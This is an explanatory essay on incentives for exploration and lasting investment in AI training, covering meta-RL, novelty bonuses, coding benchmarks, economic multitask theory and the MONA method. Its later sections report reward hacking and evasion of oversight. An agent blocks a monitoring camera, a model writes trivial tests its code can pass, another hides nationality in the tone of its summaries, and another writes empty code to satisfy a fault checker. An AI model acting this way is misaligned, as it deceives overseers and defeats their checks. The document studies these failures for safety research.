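### Scoring several attempts together

Lengthening the horizon seems simpler. In meta-reinforcement learning, a developer trains an agent on many tasks and lets it attempt each one several times. The agent remembers its earlier attempts at a task, so it can adapt without changing its weights. If the score covers all the attempts, the agent should learn to explore early and use what it finds later.

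But a long horizon is not always enough. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) showed this with a task much like the two doors. The agent had 100 pulls on a set of levers. One lever always paid 0.5. The others paid zero on average, but some paid more than 0.5. An established method called RL², which trains the agent on its total reward, earned only 56.1 on average. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull the safe lever every time. The same method did well when the safe lever paid nothing.

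Norman and Clune's explanation is that an untrained agent cannot yet make good use of what it finds. In the door example, suppose the agent tries the unknown door and then chooses between the doors at random. Each later attempt earns 4 on average, less than the safe door's 5, so exploring lowers the total reward no matter how many attempts count toward it. If three attempts count, the agent must choose the better door more than 90% of the time before exploring raises the total. Training therefore discourages exploration before the agent has learned to benefit from it, and the agent cannot learn to benefit from it without exploring.

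Their method, First-Explore, trains two policies. One is trained to earn as much reward as possible in a single episode, using information from earlier ones. The other explores, and its reward depends on how well the first policy does next. The method combines them only after training, exploring for a fixed number of episodes and then switching to the first policy. It earned 127.7 on the levers, slightly more than either of two standard algorithms designed for such problems.

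The difference was also large in a simulated maze with three reward locations. Each location had a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gave −1, and the agent could find out which only by going there. With RL² and another method that trains on total reward, the agent learned to spin on the spot and scored zero. First-Explore scored 0.47, compared with at most 0.64 for perfect play.

Norman and Clune warn that an explorer trained this way could be unsafe outside a simulation, because its own losses don't count against it. For example, a cooking robot trying out a recipe might damage the kitchen or injure someone. They suggest penalizing dangerous actions in the explorer's reward.

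Language models may be less prone to this failure, because what they have learned from text probably lets them repeat a successful action or avoid a failed one before this training begins. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used a method they called LaMer to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on its total reward over up to three attempts at each task. After each failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and started again from the same position. The reward discounted each later attempt by a factor of 0.6.

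They compared LaMer with methods that scored each attempt separately, using the same number of attempts for each training update. The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, in which the player works out where the mines are; and WebShop, a simulated shopping website. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved within one, two or three attempts. GiGPO was the best of the methods that scored attempts separately.

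| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than the model it was compared with on the first attempt and much better on later ones. We would expect this if LaMer had learned to give up some immediate success for information. A developer who tested both models on only one attempt would choose the other model, even though it learns less from its mistakes.

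Exploration may not explain all of the improvement. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so there is little to discover except which plans fail. When Jiang and colleagues gave the model a record of its earlier moves but not its reflections, it solved only 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, fewer than the model that had trained on separate attempts. Much of the benefit in Sokoban must have come from the reflections. The measure also counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which favours a model that varies its attempts even if it learns nothing from them. LaMer varied its attempts more than the models trained on separate scores.

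A discount factor of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and WebShop, while MineSweeper benefited from 0.9. Early clicks in MineSweeper reveal information that is useful on the next attempt, so it makes sense for later attempts to count for more. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because attempts at a task must run one after another.

A stricter test is whether a model trained this way can explore in games it has never seen. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a method called ORBIT to train an 8-billion-parameter language model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two others. One was a maze in which the model could see only the squares around it, and the other was Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The reward was the number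 of successes in three attempts, and they did not tell the model to reflect.

| Success on the third attempt | No further training | Attempts scored separately | Three attempts scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

These figures count only the third attempt, so a model can't raise them just by having more chances to succeed. On Mastermind, training on separate attempts made the model slightly worse at its third attempt, while scoring the attempts together more than doubled its success rate.

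The same experiment suggests that ORBIT's main gain was in using information. After failing once, the model trained on separate attempts visited an average of 4.11 new states on its next attempt, compared with 4.69 for ORBIT and 1.64 for the original model. Training on separate attempts produced most of the increase in exploration, but that model turned it into fewer later successes than ORBIT did. Exploring and using what is found both matter, as Norman and Clune's explanation implies.

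A developer could also reward only the last attempt, which favors exploration even more. In the door example, if only the second of two attempts counts, exploring on the first is worth 6.5, compared with 5 for not exploring. This reward is suitable when the first attempt is a rehearsal whose result doesn't matter. If both attempts matter in practice, exploring lowers the total from 10 to 9.5, so the same reward would encourage too much exploration.

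Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, came close to this by rewarding each attempt for its improvement over the one before. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the score on the last attempt. But they discounted later attempts, which left some weight on the first. By the final attempt, their model succeeded on 100% of WebShop tasks and 77.3% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 79.7% and 71.9% for GiGPO.

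Yang and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on LaMer, which reached 70.3% on WebShop and 68.8% on Sokoban in their tests. On both tasks it did worse than a method that scores attempts separately, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues had found. Both teams used Qwen3-4B, but Yang and colleagues let it reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned that feature off. Each team also had an interest in its own method doing well. Scoring attempts together can clearly help, but the gain seems to depend on training details that nobody has yet identified.

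All these experiments used small models and short games, with only a few attempts in training. Exploration that helps after hundreds of tasks, or in a different kind of task, would need a much longer horizon. The model would also have to keep a record of what it had found. Lin and colleagues limited training to three attempts partly because longer histories would not fit in the model's memory.

### Paying for novelty or information

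A developer can instead reward exploration directly, without waiting for it to be useful. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, or for seeing something it failed to predict. The bonus should shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, so that the agent has an incentive to move on.

Prediction errors do not shrink if the outcome is random. Suppose a third door gives no reward of its own and shows the result of a coin toss. Each toss carries one bit of surprise, however many the agent has seen. If the bonus is 6 points per bit, opening this door earns 6 points every time, more than the safe door's 5. An agent that finds the unknown door empty will then watch coin tosses forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent in a maze that stops in front of a screen of random static.

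A bonus for information gain avoids this problem by rewarding the agent only for becoming less uncertain about something that stays the same. The result of one coin toss doesn't help predict the next, so it earns no bonus. Opening the unknown door shows whether that door gives a reward, which provides about 0.88 bits of information the first time and none after that. At 6 points per bit, the first opening is worth 3 + 5.3 = 8.3 points, so the agent explores once and then chooses the better door. But an agent can also earn the bonus by learning facts that are of no use to anyone.

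Bonuses also don't teach the agent to use what it finds. Norman and Clune tested HyperX, a method that gives a novelty bonus early in training and gradually removes it. In a set of dark rooms where most of the hidden rewards were negative, HyperX moved around more than the other methods that train on total reward. But it mostly went back to places it had already visited, and it ended with a slightly negative score, while First-Explore scored 2.0.

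Developers can reward search agents only for relevant information because they know the correct answer to each training question. In *IG-Search* (2026), a search earns more when the documents it finds raise the model's confidence in the correct answer more than random documents retrieved for other questions do. A surprising but irrelevant document should therefore earn little. Comparing with no documents worked worse, because adding even irrelevant text can change the model's confidence.

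*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the overlap between the retrieved text and the correct answer. For short answers, it checks whether the answer appears anywhere in the results. This takes little computation but could be easier to exploit. For example, if the answer is a year, a page listing every year of the century would pass the check without helping to identify the right year.

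Results for search agents are mixed. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* trained an agent, InfoReasoner, to look for evidence that reduces its uncertainty. Its accuracy on HotpotQA levelled off at 42.6%, compared with 34.6% for Search-R1, and had nearly reached its plateau after two turns of search. But *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) cites an earlier study by Jin and others that found only limited gains from rewarding intermediate searches. It suggests that the benefit depends on how training uses the reward, for instance on which steps receive the credit.

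A correct final answer already rewards useful searches within the episode, so these bonuses mainly help the training procedure identify which searches were useful. They do not reward benefits that come after the episode. If an agent looking up one fact finds an archive that would help with next month's questions, a bonus based on today's answer gives it no reason to record the archive.

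## Do training rewards leave lasting capability out?

A reward for passing tests leaves out much of what makes code easy to work on later, and AI-written code is often harder to work on as a result of lacking these qualities. It is less clear that the reward causes them to be missing. In one controlled comparison, training on tests alone led AI models to fix more bugs but also to change correct code more often. The same training also led to some useful habits that weren't scored.

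An AI system can leave lasting value in its work, such as readable code, tests, notes and reusable tools, and in the model's weights, which hold the general skill it acquires in training. The work, like the factory worker's machine, is an asset whose condition may go unmeasured. Developers usually keep the weights after each training episode, so a general skill can go on raising scores for the rest of the training. But they usually reset the task, which discards a well-organised program before it can help.

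### What tests can check

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests can expose wrong answers and crashes, and older tests can also show that a change broke something that used to work. But test results don't depend on whether the program's names are clear or whether the same calculation is repeated in five places. Tests also miss mistakes on inputs that nobody thought to try.

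*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to search files written in Python. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python's rules throughout the program can pass the first tests as easily as one that keeps them in a separate part, but only the second agent can add another language without extensive rewriting. The extra work of keeping the rules separate is an investment that the first tests do not reward.

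A program can also work correctly but be unsafe. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against around half of the correct programs each model wrote.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Asking a project's maintainers is one way to find out what its tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

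The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software. The AI model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the human fix. Hidden tests check whether its patch solves the problem without breaking other functions. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed these tests.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

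Only some of these rejections concern lasting quality. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or wordy code, but others because they did not properly solve the problem or broke something else. The tests had also missed these immediate faults in how the program worked. However, METR told the maintainers not to insist on new tests, so the lack of this common kind of investment could not count against a patch.

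The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. Code quality also varied between models in ways that test scores did not capture. For example, GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

### When agents build on their own code

Poor structure should matter most when someone has to extend the program. Orlanski and colleagues gave 15 AI models 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages (196 in total). At each stage, the model received a new request and the program it had written so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. No model completed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages.

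They also measured the code's verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. Verbosity increased during 75.5% of the runs, and erosion increased during 77%. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

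| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 473 human-run Python projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| AI agents, all stages | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The human projects are an imperfect comparison, because many are mature and have had years of review, whereas the agents were writing new programs and were told only to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so the model could write better-structured code than it usually did. But even with this instruction, most of the models they tested still tended to produce code that deteriorated from stage to stage.

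The instruction also reduced the share of stages that GPT-5.5 passed from 14.8% to 9.2%, which could mean that working on tidiness leaves the model less effort for correctness. The evidence is weak, because GPT-5.3 Codex passed just as many stages with the instruction as without it. The figures without the instruction also came from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the loss.

Two other benchmarks report similar difficulties. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when agents worked continuously on the same evolving software. The agents kept adding features but increasingly failed to prevent new faults in old ones. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested whether code from 20 models stayed correct through later changes, and found that the models struggled to avoid breaking existing functions.

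An agent's score may fall over a series of tasks because its earlier code makes later work harder, or because the later tasks are harder in themselves. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two explanations. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The study used five coding systems with two AI models, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

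The table shows how often agents solved the new task with all the earlier tests also passing.

| Condition of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Starting from developers' code | Starting from its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% success rate is low partly because success required repairing an old fault that nobody had mentioned, as well as completing the new task. But agents that inherited such faults also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code. When their own code passed all the earlier tests, they did about as well as they did with the developers' code.

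Pan and colleagues conclude that the main burden on later agents is broken behaviour, not working code that is hard to build on. This is important evidence against the idea that passing tests hides a large loss of lasting value. Tests could detect much of the damage, and the agents would have known about it if someone had run those tests and told them the results.

Their study is less conclusive about hidden damage. Each agent built on only one or two earlier changes, and the developers' versions of these changes were small, with a median of 17 lines. Bad structure may take longer to cause trouble. For code that passed the earlier tests, the results on the new task alone are compatible with a disadvantage of up to 4 percentage points. The next worker was also always an AI agent, and a human may find the same code harder to follow.

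One case looks very much like neglected investment. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The human developer defined the necessary replacements once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the task used. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developer's code but failed when it started from its own.

### Does training on tests cause the shortfall?

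We cannot answer this question with these benchmarks because they test finished models that have been through many kinds of training. A model might have learned to write wordy code from public software, or from human raters who preferred longer answers. Kadam notes that researchers have not directly studied whether the training methods suspected of lengthening answers also affect code quality. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any aspect of quality besides the one they aimed to improve.

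A better test is to train copies of the same model with different rewards. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) did this in *PreciseCoder* with models of 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. The training tasks were 5,274 short programs, each with a bug in one line. One version of each model earned a reward only when its corrected program passed the tests. Another also earned a reward for precision, meaning that it changed only lines needed for the repair.

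They then tested the models on 1,205 new programs with bugs and 1,512 correct programs. They asked the models to fix the correct programs, even though the right response was to leave them unchanged.

| Model and reward | Repairs that pass the tests | Precision of edits | Lines edited per task | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
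| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, tests and precision | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B, before training | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| 9B, tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9B, tests and precision | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B, before training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
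| 27B, tests and precision | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

Training on tests alone made all three models better at repairing bugs, less precise in their edits and less likely to leave correct code alone. Among these studies, this is the clearest sign that a test reward can make an unscored quality worse. The training programs all contained bugs, so the models never saw code that needed no changes. But that cannot fully explain the result, because the models with an extra reward for precision trained on the same programs and became more restrained.

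The harm was narrower than Zhan and colleagues suggest. They say the test reward leads a model to edit more, and the 4B model's edits did grow during training. But on the new programs, edits were shorter than before training in the two smaller models and only slightly longer in the largest. After training on tests alone, all three models broke fewer correct programs, even though they made unnecessary edits to more of them.

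Some of the differences may be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues repeated the combined training three times on the 4B model, and the share of correct programs it left alone had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. The 27B model's share fell by less than that, from 31.1% to 26.9%. But all three model sizes moved in the same direction, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

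Much of the problem also existed before this training began, when the 4B model edited an average of 15 lines to fix one-line bugs. Its developer may have used a test reward earlier, so the starting model does not show what a model would do without any such training.

Effort substitution between the two tasks was weak. With the combined reward, the models passed about as many tests as with the test reward alone while editing far fewer lines, so they did not have to sacrifice much correctness to be precise. However, some variants that put more emphasis on precision passed 3 to 5 percentage points fewer tests.

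*RLPF* (2026) makes a similar comparison for speed. When the reward depended only on correctness, 36.6% of the model's correct programs failed to run faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward also covered speed. With one training run for each reward, the comparison shows how much rewarding speed helped, but not whether the correctness-only reward made programs slower than before training.

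Rewarding only the neglected quality can fail just as badly. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments in which the reward depended only on a program that looks for faults such as security weaknesses. The model learned to write empty code or only comments, where the program could find no faults.

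### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a good solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the audited problems.

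In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unrequested features.

The 59.4% overstates the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark, because a good model is especially likely to keep failing problems with faulty tests. If none of the other problems are flawed, the share is about 82 of 500, or 16%. Epoch AI estimates 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

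Faulty tests can make an AI model look worse than it is. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. The models had evidently seen those tasks in training, which inflates their scores. Neither error explains why METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests.

Training a model with tests that demand one particular design would penalise a cleaner design that used different names, and strengthen the model's habit of guessing what the test's author had in mind. We cannot tell from OpenAI's figures how common such tests are in training, because OpenAI audited a benchmark rather than training tasks.

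This error might also explain some of the failures that agents inherited from their own earlier code in Pan and colleagues' study. In 26% of those cases, the tests failed because of missing names or functions that expected different inputs. But reviewers had checked every test against its instructions, and agents did worse on the new task even when the inherited code ran normally but gave wrong results. Faulty tests are therefore unlikely to account for the main finding.

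### Skills that nobody scored

Training on results can improve an unscored skill if that skill helps produce good results. Zhan and colleagues examined the reasoning their 9B model wrote before answering. Before training, the model used the word "wait", often a sign that it was reconsidering, about 6 times per 1,000 words. After training with either reward, it used the word 12 to 15 times per 1,000 and quoted the code about 50% more often. Neither reward scored the reasoning, so this looks like a case of complementary tasks.

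The model's reasoning also became longer, but this is weaker evidence of greater skill. Kadam cites research showing that the common training method Zhan and colleagues used for the test reward has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. That bias would not by itself make the model reconsider more often per 1,000 words, although writing "wait" does not guarantee a useful check.

Training can build one part of a skill without the rest. On correct programs, the test reward encouraged the 9B model to search for bugs but not to dismiss false alarms. After training on tests alone, the model suggested about twice as many possible bugs per 1,000 words as before, but it left only about 30% of the programs alone, however many possible bugs it had considered. The model that also earned a reward for precision suggested still more possible bugs, and the more it considered, the more often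 it decided that the code was fine.

Skill learned from short programs may carry over to larger ones. After training on one-line bugs with the test reward, the 9B model solved 28.1% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 25.9%, and the 27B model solved 69.5%, up from 67.9%. These gains are about 11 and 8 problems out of 500 and could be due to chance. In the previous section's game experiments, training on separately scored attempts helped a model in an unfamiliar maze but not in Mastermind.

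Kadam also tested 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, though not more efficient code. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that raising test scores always lowers quality. But more capable models differ in many other ways, including the data and rewards their developers used.

A grader that checks only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same score. Sound reasoning has an advantage in training if it leads to the right answer more often than guesswork does. That advantage may be slight on problems the model can rarely solve properly.

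Training may also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. Suppose a model solves any given task 20% of the time. With eight independent attempts, it succeeds at least once on 83% of tasks. Now suppose training makes it solve 60% of the tasks every time and the rest never. Its score on single attempts triples, but the share of tasks it solves within eight attempts falls to 60%. The loss of variety would also hinder further training on the tasks it never solves.

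The game experiments give mixed evidence on whether this happens. In Sokoban, the best model trained on separate attempts rarely solved a puzzle after failing on its first try, which suggests that it often repeated its mistakes. In another experiment, a model trained on separate attempts tried more new things after a failure than it had before that training. The second result better shows what the training changed because it compares the same model before and after, but it comes from one small model playing simple games.

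## What can a principal do when investment cannot be measured?

A principal who cannot measure investment can make the competing work less attractive, give the agent a stake in later results, or ask someone to judge the investment directly, but each remedy has drawbacks. Experiments most clearly support ignoring early results and rewarding later ones. In a laboratory business game, people paid this way found the best strategy about twice as often as people who earned a share of all their profits.

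### Weaken the incentive

The simplest remedy is to reward measured work less. As with the teacher on a fixed wage, this protects unmeasured work only if the agent does plenty of it unprompted.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, credits Holmström (1989) with a related argument that employers should tie pay less closely to the results of innovative work because those results are especially noisy.

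In training, a developer can stop early or penalise departures from the AI model's earlier behaviour. Another option is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 10% of the actions that a starting system would take, rather than always taking the action with the highest score. This makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the starting system, so a trick that the starting system would use once in 10,000 attempts appears at most once in 1,000.

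If half of the starting system's attempts include useful notes for the next worker, and the notes don't affect the score, about half of the attempts a quantilizer selects will include notes too. If writing notes slightly lowers the score, that share will fall, but less sharply than if the system always chose its best-scoring attempt. But a quantilizer can do no better than the starting system's best attempts.

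### Give the tasks to different agents

If one person operates a machine and another maintains it, paying the operator a piece rate does not reduce the time spent on maintenance. Holmström and Milgrom study this separation in a model where an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. How burdensome each worker finds the job depends only on his total hours.

Suppose an hour on any task raises its performance measure by one unit. A worker will divide his time among several tasks only if they all pay the same for another hour, and that rate must equal his marginal cost of time, C′. The principal must therefore pay the full rate on a task even if the worker spends only a few minutes on it. The worker then bears the full risk from noise in that task's measure, which has a cost of ½r(C′)²σ², where r is his risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise.

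When two workers share a task, both bear the risk from its noisy measure. The employer can instead assign each shared task to one worker, dividing the tasks so that neither worker's total hours change. Every task gets as much attention as before and the rates stay the same, but each noisy measure now affects only one worker's pay. It is therefore never best to make both workers responsible for the same task (Proposition 5).

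Under Proposition 6, if one worker puts in fewer hours than another, the employer should rank the tasks by their noise per hour of work and give him the noisiest. An extra hour is less of a burden to him, so he needs a lower incentive rate. Because the cost of risk rises with the square of that rate, putting him in charge of noisy tasks costs the employer less.

For example, suppose there are ten one-hour tasks. Four are hard to measure, with a noise variance of 1, and six are easy to measure, with a variance of 0.1. A worker's cost is half the square of his hours, so his incentive rate equals his hours. His coefficient of risk aversion, r, is 0.1.

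| Division of the work | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours each, in any combination | 25 | 5.75 | 30.75 |
| Four hours on the hard tasks, six on the easy ones | 26 | 4.28 | 30.28 |
| Four hours on easy tasks, six on all the rest | 26 | 7.88 | 33.88 |

Specialising is slightly cheaper than dividing the work equally, even though the workers are identical and one now works longer. The worker with the easily measured tasks has the stronger incentive.

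Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that employers cannot separate tasks as freely as their model assumes. A worker can always work faster by taking less care, and an employer cannot assign speed and care to different people. An operator on a piece rate may still run the machine too hard, leaving more for the mechanic to repair. They also assume that the errors in measuring different tasks are unrelated. They offer no direct test of these two propositions.

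The proofs depend on the cost of risk, which has no counterpart in training. But separating the tasks can still stop one from displacing another. First-Explore did this by training one policy to explore and another to use what it found. A developer could similarly train one AI model to add features to a program and another to tidy the code. The second model would still need a reward for tidying well, and would have to spend effort understanding code it had not written. Separate training also loses any improvement at one task that would have come from training on the other.

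### Restrict the competing activities

Employers often find it easier to ban an activity than to limit it. An office can forbid personal phone calls, but would struggle to keep them to 2% of the working day. Holmström and Milgrom ask which private activities an employer should ban if it can only ban each one or allow it without limit.

Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth $30 to the firm, and she could spend some of her time on personal calls or on studying for a qualification. She values both, but each additional hour of either is worth less to her. In the model, her total hours depend only on her pay rate, so every hour she spends on these activities reduces her work for the firm by an hour.

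| Hours | Value of the calls | Value of the study | Value of the same hours at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $55 | $30 |
| 2 | $70 | $77 | $60 |
| 3 | $80 | $97 | $90 |
| 4 | $82 | $115 | $120 |
| 5 | $82 | $131 | $150 |

If the employee earns an extra $15 for each hour she works, she will make calls for two hours, since a third is worth only $10 to her. Those two hours are worth $70 to her and would have been worth $60 at work, so she and the firm together do better if the firm allows calls. If allowed to study, she would do so for all five hours, because even the fifth is worth $16 to her. Those five hours are worth $131 to her but would have been worth $150 at work, so the firm should ban study. Study is worth more to her than the same number of hours of calls, but she would spend too long on it.

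If she earns only an extra $5 an hour, she makes calls for three hours. The calls are worth $80 but cost $90 of work, so the firm should ban calls as well. In general, an agent with stronger incentives should have more freedom (Proposition 3). When performance is harder to measure, incentives should be weaker and bans more common (Proposition 4). Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission has more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage.

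It gives a second explanation for the electronics firms that employed their own salespeople where sales were hard to measure. A firm may find it easier to stop employees than independent representatives from selling other companies' products. The same evidence fits the explanation based on customers' goodwill, so it does not show which is right.

A firm can protect investment by restricting the measured work. If a factory stops its production line for a few hours each month, a worker on a piece rate loses no pay by oiling the machine during that time. But the factory loses output even in months when the machine needs no maintenance.

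A developer could do something similar by setting a coding system's final test score after 80 of its 100 steps and leaving the last 20 for tidying the code. Tidying would then no longer compete with passing the tests. The reward would still not encourage it, so the system would use those steps well only if it already tended to tidy its code.

### Lengthen the horizon

Ownership or a longer horizon gives an agent a reason to invest, as with the Pakistani farmers' manure, but it also exposes the agent to noise in later results. The two-period example shows how much this limits the remedy. If the worker receives a share s of the credit for second-period output, total output is 20 + 8s − 4s². If she also dislikes risk, her uncertain pay adds a cost of ½rσ²s², and the best share is

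s = 8/(8 + rσ²)

With no noise, she should get full credit, and the surplus is 24. If rσ² is 8, the best share is a half and the surplus is 22. If rσ² is 24, the best share is a quarter and the surplus is 21, barely above the 20 she would produce without investing. Results are likely to be noisier the longer the principal has to wait for them.

An AI model in training cannot own the code it writes or sell it later. A developer can instead score several attempts or tasks together, as in the experiments on exploration, but this slows down feedback. If one score covers ten tasks, the same amount of work produces a tenth as many scores, and it is harder to tell from each score which step helped.

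A longer horizon can also reward investment in cheating. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated agent that is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learns to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera takes a few steps now and brings a larger reward later, so a long horizon encourages it just as it encourages useful investment.

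### Use judgement instead of a formula

A supervisor may be able to tell by looking at a machine that a worker has cared for it, even if nobody can measure its condition. Pay based on this kind of judgement is common. Brown and Andrabi report that managers determine at least part of the pay of 85% of full-time American employees. In their own trial, basing pay on managers' judgement raised test scores without the apparent harm of test-based pay.

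A bonus based on the firm's judgement is difficult to enforce. Suppose a firm pays its worker 1 for each unit of first-period output and keeps the extra second-period output. If she spends 4 hours improving the machine, she loses 4 in pay and the firm gains 8. The firm promises her a bonus of 4 for a well-kept machine, but no court could check whether she has earned it.

Once she has done the work, the firm can save 4 by claiming to be dissatisfied. But if its workers then stop trusting it, it loses a net gain of 4 from every later machine. So keeping the promise is worthwhile if the firm expects at least one more such gain on average, for instance if each round has an even chance of leading to another. A firm that is about to close, or whose workers never hear about broken promises, has less reason to keep its promise.

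A developer doesn't face this problem, because training doesn't depend on the AI model trusting a promise. The developer's difficulty is finding an overseer who can tell which steps will be useful later.

### Approval in AI training

Farquhar and colleagues call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the reward from that step and all later ones. MONA adjusts each step to increase only

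immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another AI model.

In the example with two doors, the safe door gives 5 points and the unknown door gives 3 on average. If the agent will have three more attempts, an overseer can estimate that the information is worth 1.5 points on each and add 4.5 points of approval. Opening the unknown door is then worth 7.5 points, so the agent explores even though training optimizes only one step at a time. Once the agent knows what is behind the door, the approval falls to zero.

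Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. The code's score depended on how many tests it passed.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could pass without solving the whole problem. Its training score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the training score was lower and the code did better on the separate tests.

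Both methods used the same scores, but ordinary training also used the code's score to shape how the model wrote tests, so thorough tests became a disadvantage. Like a fixed wage, MONA removed that disadvantage without rewarding thoroughness.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

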